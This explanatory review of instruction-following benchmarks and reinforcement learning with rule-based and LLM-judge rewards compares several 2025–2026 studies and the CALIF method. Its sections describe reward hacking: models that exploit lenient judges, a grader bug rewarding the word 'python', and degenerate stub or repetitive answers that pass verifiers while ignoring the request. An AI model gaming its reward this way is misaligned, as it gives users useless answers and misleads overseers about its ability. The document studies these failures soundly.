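When Pyatkin and colleagues released IFBench in July 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. In late November 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 had the top score, 83.3%, on the *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. An earlier Grok model and MiniMax-M3 both scored 82.9%.

In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), which created IFBench, published a post explaining why the benchmark had not saturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its overall index of model intelligence because the benchmark no longer separated the best models well enough. The company still runs it on new models.

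Artificial Analysis uses 294 prompts and runs each five times. A model that scores 83% can reliably obey one or two checkable rules, including some awkward ones, but its answers may still be poor. *LIFT* (2026), a more recent benchmark paper, describes further gaps in IFBench: the rules apply to the whole response rather than to parts of it, each prompt has at most two rules, and no rule specifies what the content must include.

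A high IFBench score in 2026 is also weaker evidence of generalisation than the same score in 2025. The benchmark's constraints and code are public, so a developer can train on those rules or on close imitations of them. We know which rules were in Tülu-DPO's training data, but not which were in Grok 4.3's.

Low scores are hard to interpret as well. In May, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku all scored between 54.3% and 58.6% on IFBench, although Opus 4.7 was near the top of the overall index. Models from the same developer tended to have similar scores, whatever their general ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of training on skills such as coding, which would explain why capable models can do badly. Some models may also break an odd rule when following it would spoil their answer to the request.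 A user might well prefer that, but IFBench would count it as a failure.

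## From hard constraints to soft constraints

A model could learn to follow every rule in IFBench without improving at soft constraints, such as sounding reassuring. Zeng and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the skill carries over. They trained the same models on hard constraints, on soft constraints and on a mixture, then tested them on benchmarks that include soft constraints. They concluded that training on hard constraints alone is enough, because accurate rewards matter more than varied constraints.

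Their training prompts came from VerInstruct, a dataset of about 22,000 prompts that Peng and colleagues built for the VerIF experiments. They took existing instructions with good responses and had a language model list constraints that each response already met, such as a particular style. Scripts added constraints on length and keywords. The finished prompts have 6.2 constraints on average, and few are unrealistic because each began with a real response.

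Zeng and colleagues used programs to check the hard constraints and a language model, Qwen3-32B, to judge the soft ones. A response earned 1 if it met every constraint and 0 otherwise. They tested on two benchmarks that mix hard and soft constraints, CFBench and FollowBench, and three that contain only hard constraints, IFEval, IFBench and Multi-IF. Multi-IF extends IFEval to three-turn conversations in eight languages. The scores are the percentage of prompts on which the response met every constraint.

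| Model | Benchmark | Before | Hard-only | Soft-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | CFBench | 44 | 49 | 47 | 51 |
| | FollowBench | 61.40 | 68.96 | 68.73 | 69.07 |
| | Average of all five | 51.56 | 57.85 | 55.18 | 57.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | CFBench | 57 | 60 | 58 | 60 |
| | FollowBench | 73.06 | 75.12 | 74.19 | 74.99 |
| | Average of all five | 61.98 | 64.70 | 62.43 | 65.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | CFBench | 55 | 57 | 56 | 57 |
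| | FollowBench | 67.28 | 67.79 | 67.21 | 67.70 |
| | Average of all five | 60.58 | 62.37 | 61.54 | 61.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | CFBench | 17 | 22 | 22 | 25 |
| | FollowBench | 50.40 | 53.65 | 54.11 | 53.61 |
| | Average of all five | 40.65 | 46.50 | 44.11 | 46.74 |

Hard-only training raised all four models' scores on both mixed benchmarks, by 0.5 to 7.6 points. The gains on CFBench also carried over from English to Chinese, since VerInstruct is in English and CFBench is in Chinese. These gains are the strongest direct evidence that training on checkable rules also helps with soft constraints.

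The table doesn't support the abstract's stronger claim that hard-only models consistently beat models trained on mixed data. Hard-only training has the higher average for two models and mixed training for the other two, and no gap is larger than 0.6 points. The averages are also biased towards hard-only training, because three of the five benchmarks contain only hard constraints. On CFBench, mixed training is ahead by two points for one model and three for another, and level for the rest. On FollowBench, the two methods differ by at most 0.2 points for every model.

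Training on hard constraints gives a higher average than soft-only training for all four models, but most of that lead comes from the hard benchmarks. On CFBench the lead is at most two points, and on FollowBench the results range from 0.9 points ahead to 0.5 points behind.

Gaps this small may be chance. CFBench has 1,000 prompts, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of prompts alone. The paper also gives only one score per configuration, with no error bars. The gains over the untrained models are less likely to be chance, at least for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama.

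### Whether the gains are in soft constraints at all

Improvement on hard constraints alone can substantially raise the score on a mixed benchmark. If a prompt has two hard and two soft constraints, and a model meets each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all four 41% of the time. If training raises its success on each hard constraint to 90% but doesn't change its success on the soft ones, such as tone and style, it meets all four 52% of the time. That 11-point gain is larger than any in the table. Zeng and colleagues don't report separate scores for hard and soft constraints, so their gains could come from the hard ones alone.

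CFBench scores also depend heavily on the judge. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, gave three judges the same responses from Qwen2.5-7B. When each judge assessed all of a prompt's criteria at once, without reasoning first, the responses scored 55% with GPT-5.1 and 80% with GPT-4o. The range narrowed to 62–74% when the judges reasoned about one criterion at a time.

The published figures for Qwen2.5-7B differ just as widely. Before any extra training, it scores 44% on CFBench in Zeng and colleagues' table and 74% in Peng and colleagues', on what both call the instruction satisfaction rate. Comparisons within a single paper are safer because the judge is presumably the same throughout, but a lenient judge can still hide differences in how well the models handle tone.

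### How often judges miss violations

Zeng and colleagues attribute their results to the accuracy of the reward. To measure that accuracy, they had three experts label responses to 100 prompts with hard constraints from IFEval and 100 with soft constraints from CFBench. The experts agreed closely on the hard constraints (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) and fairly well on the soft ones (0.78).

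In the table, precision is the share of a grader's passes that were correct. The "caught" columns give the share of failing responses that the grader marked as failing.

| Grader | Precision, hard | Precision, soft | Caught, hard | Caught, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 96.0 | – | 81.2 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.0 | 86.3 | 65.7 | 63.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.7 | 78.2 | 44.1 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5 | 74.5 | 30.6 | 20.9 |
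| Qwen3-32B, one constraint at a time | 82.6 | 83.5 | 59.3 | 54.7 |

A judge can have a precision of 74.5% and still barely distinguish good responses from bad ones. Suppose 70 of 100 responses meet their constraints. A judge that passed everything would have a precision of 70%. A judge that passed those 70 and 24 of the 30 bad ones would have a precision of 70/94, or 74.5%, and would catch 20% of the violations. Those are almost exactly Qwen3-32B's figures for soft constraints.

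Much of the trouble comes from asking a judge to check several constraints at once. Qwen3-32B caught more than twice as many soft violations when it checked constraints one at a time. Pan and colleagues found the same effect with GPT-4.1, whose balanced accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when it judged criteria separately. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and its accuracy on violated ones, so guessing gives 50%.

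How often judges err depends on the model and the case. Pan and colleagues collected difficult cases on which strong judges had disagreed. GPT-4o scored 56% on these, barely better than guessing, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 83%. (OpenAI's o3 scored higher, but the reference labels were partly based on its own judgments.) On easier cases, GPT-4o scored 84%. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.82 between a GPT-4o-mini judge and human annotators on semantic, business and legal constraints, and treats that as reliable enough for its benchmark.

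When violations are rare, a judge can agree with human annotators most of the time and still be poor at detecting them. In *MCJudgeBench*, human annotators marked 555 of 653 constraints as met, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85% of the time. The judges were less reliable on the rarer labels, "partial" and "no", which are the cases where the reward has to signal an error during training.

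Soft constraints don't seem to be inherently harder to judge than hard ones. In Pan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o correctly judged 75% of criteria about style and 67% of criteria about form, such as quantities and ordering. o3-mini did better on form (87%) than on style (79%). The advantage of hard constraints is that a program can replace the judge.

In Zeng and colleagues' training runs, the soft-only model earned about 4% more reward than the hard-only model but did about 2% worse on the tests. They take this as a sign that the soft-only model had learned to exploit the judge. A simpler explanation could be that the two models faced different constraints and different graders, since a judge that misses most violations will give more reward even to a model that isn't exploiting it. Better evidence of exploitation would be a judge's scores rising during training while human ratings of the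 same responses stayed flat.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

Zeng and colleagues tested directly whether the reward's accuracy matters by adding errors to the reward in hard-only training. With probability p, they set a response's reward to 1 whether or not it met the constraints. The model got no worse with p up to 10%, and it improved slightly on IFEval. Above 10%, performance generally fell as p rose.

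They then estimated the equivalent p for the soft-only and mixed models from how many violations the judge missed. At the same level of error, the three kinds of training gave almost the same IFEval scores. They take this as evidence that the accuracy of the rewards, rather than the kind of constraint, determines the result. Their account of CFBench is harder to follow, because they say that the hard-only model still significantly outperformed the others there but conclude that hard-only training with inaccurate rewards fails to generalise.

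A formula in Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, helps explain why small amounts of noise do little harm. If errors are random, they shrink the learning signal by a factor of

J = 1 − (share of bad responses passed) − (share of good responses failed)

With Zeng and colleagues' noise, a share p of the bad responses pass and no additional good ones fail, so J is 1 − p. When p is 10%, 90% of the signal remains. The formula is exact only for algorithms that, unlike GRPO, don't divide by the group's standard deviation, but it gives a sense of scale.

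The same formula raises a problem for Zeng and colleagues' explanation when applied to the judge. The judge, Qwen3-32B, passed 79% of the responses that violated soft constraints, so its J can't be above 0.21. Yet soft-only training with this judge raised Qwen2.5-7B's FollowBench score by 7.3 points, compared with 7.6 for hard-only training with near-exact rewards. If reward accuracy were almost all that mattered, the gap should have been much wider. Perhaps practice on soft constraints made up for the inaccurate rewards, or perhaps FollowBench isn't sensitive enough to show the difference.

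A judge's errors aren't random either, so a model can learn to write whatever a particular judge wrongly approves of. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the grader wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python". The trained model got 0.6% of the problems right, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct grader. When the faulty rule applied only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. Errors that a model can exploit may do more damage than the same number of random errors, so the noise experiment probably understates the risk of training with a judge that makes them.

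*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects to random-noise experiments on similar grounds, because real verifiers are usually deterministic and make the same mistake every time they score the same response.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested both kinds of error on programming tasks. When they inverted all the test results for a random 20% of groups of responses, the trained model's score fell by less than one point on average, though with an uncertainty of a few points. They also replaced the tests with a language model judge that predicted whether the code would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each judge was used in only one run, but the results suggest that a decent judge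 can be nearly as good as an exact check and that a weak one is much worse.

### Changing the grader and keeping the constraints

Zeng and colleagues' main comparison changes both the kind of constraint and the accuracy of the grader. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) changed only the grader. They trained Cohere's Command R7B on 56,339 prompts whose constraints all came from IFEval's list, and rewarded it using either exact rules or an LLM judge with a checklist. The scores below are from step 200 of training.

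| Reward | IFEval |
|---|---|
| No training | 73.89 |
| The original model as judge, generated checklist | 73.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge, generated checklist | 84.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge, checklist of the true constraints | 86.58 |
| Exact rules | 87.20 |

The model learned nothing from a weak judge. A good judge with the right checklist brought its score within 0.6 points of the score with exact rules, though GPT-OSS-120B missed 29% of violations in a separate test. Mistakes in the generated checklist lowered the score by another 2.6 points, more than the judge's mistakes did. Accuracy therefore matters, but most of the gain in this experiment did not require exact checks.

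After 500 steps, the judge-trained model had also improved at mathematics, which wasn't in the training data. Its score on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 87.6% to 90.2%, while the model trained with exact rules scored 87.8%. The generated checklists may have covered the request itself as well as the formal constraints, which could explain the difference. Either way, this result doesn't suggest that skills learned from exact rewards transfer especially well.

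The best training recipe in Zeng and colleagues' paper keeps some soft constraints. After a short pilot run, it drops every prompt on which the model never earned a reward, then limits each remaining prompt to at most one soft constraint. For Qwen2.5-7B, mixed training gave a CFBench score of 51. Filtering the prompts raised it to 54, and limiting the soft constraints raised it to 57, eight points above the score from hard-only training.

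Zeng and colleagues attribute the gains from both steps to more accurate rewards. This explanation fits the limit on soft constraints, because judges do better with fewer constraints to check. It fits the filter less well, though the filter accounts for most of the improvement across the five benchmarks. When every response to a prompt fails, GRPO gets no training signal, accurate or inaccurate, so the prompt mostly wastes a place in the batch.

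Such prompts are common when the reward is all-or-nothing. If a model meets each of six constraints 60% of the time, independently, it meets all six less than 5% of the time. In a group of eight responses, none will meet all six about 68% of the time. This may also be why Zeng and colleagues found little benefit from using more than about a quarter of the available constraints per prompt. Pyatkin and colleagues, whose reward gave partial credit, got better results with five or six constraints than with three.

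### Attention as evidence for a general skill

Zeng and colleagues base their claim of a "transferable meta-skill" on the shift in attention weights from the constraints to the request. On IFEval, the hard-only model's average weight on the request rose by 0.38 and its weight on the constraints fell by 0.46, in the paper's units. The soft-only model's weight on the request fell by 0.40 and its weight on the constraints rose by 0.36. The trends on CFBench were similar.

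The paper interprets this as a sign that the hard-only model has internalised how to follow constraints, so it can attend less to them and more to the request. But a model that had started to neglect its constraints would show the same pattern. The hard-only model's good scores are evidence against neglect of hard constraints, but not of soft ones, which the paper doesn't score separately. The paper acknowledges that it has no quantitative measure of the skill.

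Average attention weights are weak evidence in any case, because a model might need to attend to "at most 100 words" only once, early in a response, if it carries the information forward in other ways. A stronger test would intervene, for example by blocking attention to the constraints partway through a response and checking whether the hard-only model still follows them.

### VerIF and the opposite result

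Seven months before Zeng and colleagues, Peng and colleagues had also trained on VerInstruct and reached almost the opposite conclusion. Their method, VerIF, checks hard constraints with code and has a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judge the soft ones. Half the reward is for meeting all the hard constraints and half is for meeting all the soft ones. They started from the Tülu 3 model after SFT, then removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed.

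| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code for hard, judge for soft (VerIF) | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| Judge for both | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Judge for soft, nothing for hard | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Code for hard, nothing for soft | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |

Training the model with rewards for only the hard constraints lowered its CFBench score by four points, while rewarding only the soft ones raised it by ten. The soft reward also produced a larger gain than the hard reward on IFEval, which has no soft constraints. In these results, training on soft constraints improved performance on hard ones, but training on hard constraints worsened performance on soft ones.

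Differences in the training prompts may explain the conflict. VerInstruct prompts average between one and two hard constraints and nearly five soft ones. Peng and colleagues appear to have left the prompts unchanged when they switched off the judge, so the soft constraints no longer affected the reward and the model could have learned to ignore them. Zeng and colleagues describe their hard-only data as a separate subset of VerInstruct. If they removed the soft constraints from those prompts, their model had none to ignore during training. They don't explain how they made the split, and nobody has compared the two set-ups directly.

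The starting models were different too. Zeng and colleagues used finished chat models that had already been trained extensively to follow instructions, whereas the Tülu model had only been through supervised training and had more left to learn about soft constraints. Peng and colleagues also chose their checkpoints by IFEval score. In the run that rewarded only hard constraints, this might have favoured a checkpoint that did well on rules and badly on everything else.

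The labels "hard" and "soft" are also applied inconsistently. Peng and colleagues' main text lists format as a hard constraint, but their appendix counts it as soft because a script can't check some formats, such as a required hierarchy. By the appendix's count, 22.3% of the constraints are hard, all of them length limits or keywords. Zeng and colleagues quote the same percentage, apparently as a share of prompts. If they used the appendix's labels, their hard-only models learned from a narrower set of rules than "hard" suggests, which makes the gains more impressive. Their soft-only models would have practiced some formats, so their gains on IFEval wouldn't come purely from training on matters like tone.

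Peng and colleagues' results support the idea that a judge's accuracy matters. When they used a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, to judge soft constraints during training, the trained model met 62.0% of individual constraints on FollowBench, the same as before training. After they trained that judge on about 130,000 of QwQ-32B's verdicts, a model trained with it met 68.8%, about the same as one trained with QwQ-32B as the judge (68.6%).

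They also tested how often graders could pick the response that followed instructions better from a pair. When the worse response broke only hard constraints, code was correct 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B 31.5%. When it broke only soft constraints, code was correct 13.2% of the time and QwQ-32B 48.1%. Ties presumably counted as errors, which would explain scores so far below 50%. QwQ-32B was especially poor at checking length and keywords. Although it was correct on less than half of the soft pairs, using it as a judge still raised CFBench by ten points.

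A later ablation also found that rule-based rewards help when combined with model-based ones. Removing the rule-based rewards from the method in *Instructions are all you need* (2025) lowered the reported scores by 1.7 to 6.9 points.

### Gains by type of constraint

If rule training teaches a general skill, it should produce gains on many types of constraint. Peng and colleagues broke down their IFEval results by constraint type and found clear improvement on most types, including some that VerInstruct doesn't cover, though the gains were larger on the types it does cover. But VerIF also rewards soft constraints, and IFEval tests only hard ones, so this breakdown provides little evidence about whether training on hard constraints improves performance on soft ones.

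*MDP-GRPO* is more relevant, because its rewards come only from rule checkers. The team trained two small models on 3,000 prompts, each with one to six constraints drawn from 26 types. The gains were mostly in deterministic constraints such as length, and were small for language. But programs could check all 26 types, and training rewarded them, so the small gains for language show that training had a limited effect on something it rewarded directly. They don't show whether the training would have improved tone.

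FollowBench is the better test because it includes soft constraints that the model was never rewarded for meeting. The scores are again the percentage of prompts for which the response met every constraint.

| Model | Training | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 45.1 | 52.9 |
| | Standard GRPO | 62.4 | 53.2 |
| | Best modified version on FollowBench | 64.3 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 46.8 | 59.8 |
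| | Standard GRPO | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| | Best modified version on FollowBench | 59.1 | 59.9 |

Standard GRPO raised IFEval scores by 17 points for Gemma and 12 for Llama, but barely changed their FollowBench scores. The modified versions of GRPO change how it samples responses or calculates advantages, to handle groups with similar rewards. One of them raised Gemma's FollowBench score by almost seven points, so the outcome depends partly on the training algorithm. None raised Llama's by more than a fraction of a point at this group size of eight.

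Zeng and colleagues trained the same Llama model on hard constraints and reported a gain of 3.3 points on FollowBench. The two set-ups are too different to compare closely. Even the untrained model's IFEval score is 74.1 in one paper and 46.8 in the other. FollowBench also contains hard constraints, so getting much better at following rules should have raised the score a little even without transfer to soft constraints. That makes the flat results for standard GRPO more discouraging, and it makes Zeng and colleagues' smaller gains harder to attribute to better handling of tone or style.

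## When rules are obeyed and the answer gets worse

Benchmarks like CFBench and FollowBench mostly count the constraints a response meets. A model's score on them can rise while its answers get less useful, so Yoon and colleagues measured constraint satisfaction and response quality separately. They used IFBench's loose accuracy to measure constraint satisfaction. For quality, they gave LLM judges the request without its constraints and asked them to rate the response from 1 to 10.

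The first comparison covered frontier models and averaged the ratings of three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Models that satisfied more of the constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. Those models weren't worse at the underlying tasks, because every model got high ratings when it was given the requests without the constraints. Ratings fell once the constraints were added, and they fell most for the models that obeyed them most often.

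In one case, the constraint was to include exactly five numbers. Without it, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a proper explanation, which the judges rated 9.33. With it, the model's entire response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which they rated 2.00. The model could easily have met the constraint by writing an explanation that contained five numbers.

The way quality was measured explains part of the pattern across models. The judges don't see the constraints, as in Pyatkin and colleagues' earlier comparison, so some negative relationship would appear even if every model handled its constraints perfectly.

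Comparing versions of the same model avoids some of this problem. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of checkpoints from OLMo 3, a family of open models from Ai2, from before and after the RLVR stage. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints but gave lower-quality responses. But that stage also covered other tasks, so the comparison can't establish that the constraint rewards caused the decline.

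### What the reward leaves out

The diagnosis starts from the Bayes' rule argument introduced earlier. In logarithms, the best response to a request x with constraints c is the response y that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The verifier's reward stands in for the first term. For a prompt with n constraints, Yoon and colleagues used the share that the response meets:

r_ver = (1/n) Σ v_i, where v_i is 1 if the response passes verifier i and 0 if it fails

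Training can therefore push the second term down without any penalty from the verifiers. To see whether that happens, they took the final response, removed the constraints from the prompt, and calculated how likely the earlier checkpoint would have been to write it. Their measure is the average log-probability per token,

ℓ = (1/|y|) Σ log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

where π is the earlier checkpoint and |y| is the number of tokens. An ℓ of −1 means that the checkpoint gave each token a probability of about 37% on average (a geometric mean). An ℓ of −5 corresponds to less than 1%. In the OLMo 3 pairs, ℓ was lower after RLVR, as the argument predicts.

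Dividing log-probability by length can change which text scores higher. Suppose the stub "Practice makes perfect" has 4 tokens with an average log-probability of −6, while a good explanation has 120 tokens with an average of −1.2. Their total log-probabilities are −24 and −144, so Bayes' rule applied literally ranks the stub higher. Any particular long text is improbable because there are so many ways to write one. Averaging fixes this, but it doesn't follow from the formula. The derivation is good evidence that the reward has a gap, but weaker support for any particular way of filling it.

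### Training on the verifiers alone

In a controlled test, Yoon and colleagues used IF-RLVR to train five model configurations: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a thinking stage before the answer, and Tülu-DPO 8B. They used the 95,373 training prompts released by Pyatkin and colleagues, each with one to five constraints. Most runs made four passes through the data with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the responses.

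Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in every configuration. Constraint satisfaction rose most and quality fell most on rules about words, where the models had started weakest. Responses to those prompts also became much shorter.

One IFBench prompt contains a question about what a Python function does and a rule against repeating any word more than five times. Qwen3-1.7B originally answered in three clear sentences, which obeyed the rule and scored 7. After IF-RLVR, it answered "config", which also obeyed the rule but scored 1. Rules that set a maximum or forbid something are easy to satisfy by writing almost nothing.

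The models were also tested on AdvancedIF (only its complex single-turn requests), FollowBench and ComplexBench, and the table gives their scores before and after IF-RLVR. The AdvancedIF and FollowBench columns show the percentage of responses that met every criterion. On ComplexBench, "semantic" covers requirements about meaning, "utility" whether the answer is useful and factually correct, and "format" both format and length.

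| Model | AdvancedIF | FollowBench | Semantic | Utility | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.1 → 12.4 | 53.8 → 48.1 | 53.6 → 47.4 | 51.1 → 40.9 | 50.7 → 50.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 23.9 → 23.6 | 58.7 → 58.4 | 60.1 → 57.0 | 54.9 → 50.9 | 51.5 → 55.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9 → 29.0 | 64.7 → 64.1 | 63.5 → 58.4 | 60.3 → 52.6 | 55.6 → 56.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 41.1 → 44.6 | 67.7 → 68.9 | 67.4 → 66.5 | 63.3 → 62.6 | 57.7 → 63.1 |
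| Tülu-DPO 8B | 27.7 → 28.4 | 65.3 → 58.9 | 60.8 → 56.4 | 58.9 → 50.0 | 51.4 → 55.4 |

With four more measures from the same benchmarks included, the trained models beat their base policies in only 14 of 45 comparisons. The ComplexBench scores are the most informative because they separate kinds of constraint that most benchmarks mix together. Format scores, which are closest to the trained rules, rose in four of the five configurations, while semantic and utility scores fell in all five. In this experiment, training on hard constraints made models worse at following soft constraints and at answering the request.

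Qwen3-4B in thinking mode is the main exception. It accounts for six of the 14 wins, including gains of 3.5 points on AdvancedIF and 1.2 on FollowBench, and its semantic and utility scores fell by less than a point. Qwen3-1.7B also lost much less in thinking mode than without it. Perhaps a model that can draft and check its answer finds more responses that both pass the verifiers and answer the request, so training favours stubs less. The 4B thinking run also made three passes through the data instead of four, which may have limited the damage. Even so, the model's response quality on IFBench fell.

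Other teams have seen the same collapse. In *LIFT*, Qwen2.5-7B trained on IFTrain gained 16 points on IFBench but lost 1.8 on AdvancedIF and 0.8 on ComplexBench. The median length of its answers to held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps, and to 18 after 390. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the model answered only "China" and got full marks.

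*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar problem in a company's in-house model. The verifier reward again rose as responses got much shorter. When a system instruction called for an acrostic spelling "EXAMPLE", the model wrote only the initials and did not answer the user's question.

### A likelihood bonus with a ceiling

Yoon and colleagues tried adding the missing p(y | x) to the reward on Qwen3-1.7B. They gave any response with a positive verifier reward a bonus of 0.1 × e^ℓ, and they calculated ℓ under the frozen base policy. Average response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, lower than the 2.16 it reached with the verifiers alone.

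The model had learned to repeat itself. After a phrase has appeared several times, the next repetition is easy to predict, so each extra copy raises the average likelihood. The average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and the share of unique two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%. Average ℓ rose from −1.50 to −0.68, far above the average for the model's ordinary answers.

Their working method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards likelihood only up to a point. It works as follows:

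1. Before training, the base policy writes two responses to each training prompt, one with the constraints in the prompt and one without.
2. The base policy scores both responses as answers to the request alone. The score of the response written with constraints is the lower bound, ℓ0. The score of the response written without them is the upper bound, ℓ1.
3. During training, each new response gets its own ℓ, calculated in the same way under the frozen base policy.
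4. If ℓ is below ℓ0, the response gets only its verifier reward. If ℓ is between the bounds and the verifier reward is positive, the response gets a bonus α, set to 0.1. If ℓ is above ℓ1, the total reward is zero.

The lower bound, ℓ0, measures how well the base policy already answered the request under constraints. The upper bound, ℓ1, is based on the assumption that the base policy answers the plain request well, so a much likelier text is probably repetitive. Because each bound comes from a single sampled response, ℓ0 is sometimes above ℓ1. In that case, no response earns the bonus, and responses above ℓ1 still get zero.

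For the vaccine prompt, with its word limit and required keyword, we can use invented likelihoods of −1.5 for ℓ0 and −1.1 for ℓ1.

| Response | Verifier reward | ℓ | CALIF reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Practice makes perfect." | 1 | −6.0 (below ℓ0) | 1 |
| Clear explanation, 92 words, has "practice" | 1 | −1.3 (between the bounds) | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| "Vaccines help your body practice", repeated to fill 100 words | 1 | −0.5 (above ℓ1) | 0 |
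| Best explanation, 118 words, has "practice" | 0.5 | −1.2 (between the bounds) | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 |

In this group, GRPO assigns advantages of about +0.75 to the stub, +0.98 to the clear explanation, −1.56 to the repetition and −0.17 to the explanation that ran too long. Training still reinforces the stub substantially, so it may seem surprising that such a small bonus works.

The likely reason is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation when it computes advantages. Later in training, most groups might contain only passing responses. If two of four passing responses are real explanations with a reward of 1.1 and two are stubs with a reward of 1, the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same if the bonus were 0.001 instead of 0.1. With the verifiers alone, the model would learn nothing from this group. So even a tiny bonus can have a large effect once all the responses in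 a group comply. This fits the finding that CALIF preserved response quality at every α tested, from 0.001 to 1.

A small bonus also avoids a problem with Pyatkin and colleagues' mixed reward, under which a response could sometimes score higher by breaking a constraint. In Yoon and colleagues' reward, each constraint is worth at least 0.2 because a prompt has at most five, so a bonus of 0.1 can't make up for breaking one.

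### What CALIF preserves and what it gives up

Across the five configurations, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64% and left response quality about the same, at 4.59. The compliance gain was only 43% of the gain from ordinary IF-RLVR. When GPT-5.6 Sol compared pairs of answers from the two methods in both orders, it consistently preferred CALIF's in 1,065 cases and IF-RLVR's in 222, with 213 ties.

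The lower bound can explain the loss of compliance. If the base policy ignores a strange constraint and answers normally, its response sets a high lower bound. A response that obeys the constraint will probably read less naturally and miss the bonus. CALIF therefore gives more reward for obeying constraints that fit easily into an ordinary answer, which are often the ones users care about.

CALIF beat the base policies in 40 of 45 comparisons on the rubric-based benchmarks. Semantic scores on ComplexBench rose by 1.4 to 4.0 points in all five configurations, although no verifier checked anything semantic. This is some of the better evidence for transfer to soft constraints, because the score excludes format rules. Three of the five exceptions were small drops in utility, so CALIF seems to preserve how well answers serve the request without improving it much.

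It's harder to tell how much of the semantic gain comes from practising rules. CALIF also trains the model towards responses to which its earlier version assigned high probability, and that alone might improve a small model's answers. A run with the likelihood bonus and no verifier reward would help separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one. The error bars come from repeated evaluations of one trained model, so they don't cover differences between training runs.

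Removing parts of the method from the Qwen3-1.7B run showed that both bounds matter:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |

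Without the lower bound, stubs qualify for the bonus and the result looks like ordinary IF-RLVR. Answers get longer and somewhat worse without the upper bound. The exact position of the bounds matters less. Yoon and colleagues also estimated them from eight sampled responses instead of one, and both a narrower and a wider version gave similar results.

A stronger KL penalty, a seemingly simpler way to keep the model close to the base policy, protected response quality but left little improvement in constraint satisfaction. The same model was tested with seven values of β from 0 to 0.05. By the time a higher β had brought quality back to 3.98, constraint satisfaction was only 23.00%, less than one point above its starting value. CALIF gained more than six points at about the same quality.

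In theory, the KL penalty should have done much better. In the idealised solution described earlier, a β of 0.05 multiplies the odds of any passing response over any failing one by e^20 (about 485 million). The model would obey nearly every trained rule and still write its usual mix of answers. A perfect score on IFBench would be unlikely even then, because it tests new rules, but a gain of under one point suggests that real training ended far from the idealised solution. The KL penalty penalises every change to the model's responses, including the changes needed to obey a constraint. CALIF leaves more room for those changes because it scores a response against the request alone.

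Yoon and colleagues also replaced the likelihood bonus with a bonus from an LLM judge, which scored how well each response answered the request. The judge was either the base policy itself or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. Training with the larger judge produced higher response quality than CALIF on both models tested (5.43 against 5.23 for Tülu-DPO, and 5.32 against 4.95 for Qwen3-4B in thinking mode). This is partly because the judge used the same prompt in training as in the evaluation. CALIF did better than both judges on all ten of the other measures for Tülu-DPO and on seven of the ten for Qwen3-4B. It also needs no extra model, and at most one extra pass through the frozen base policy for each response.

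### How much of the loss is the price of obedience?

Some loss of quality is reasonable. If a user wants an explanation in which no word appears more than five times, the best possible answer may be worse than the best answer without that rule, and the user may be happy to accept that loss. The judge can't take this into account when rating quality, because it doesn't see the rule. Its instructions mention "the specified constraints", but the request it receives has none. The judge is also told to look for depth, so it may mark down a short answer even when it is adequate.

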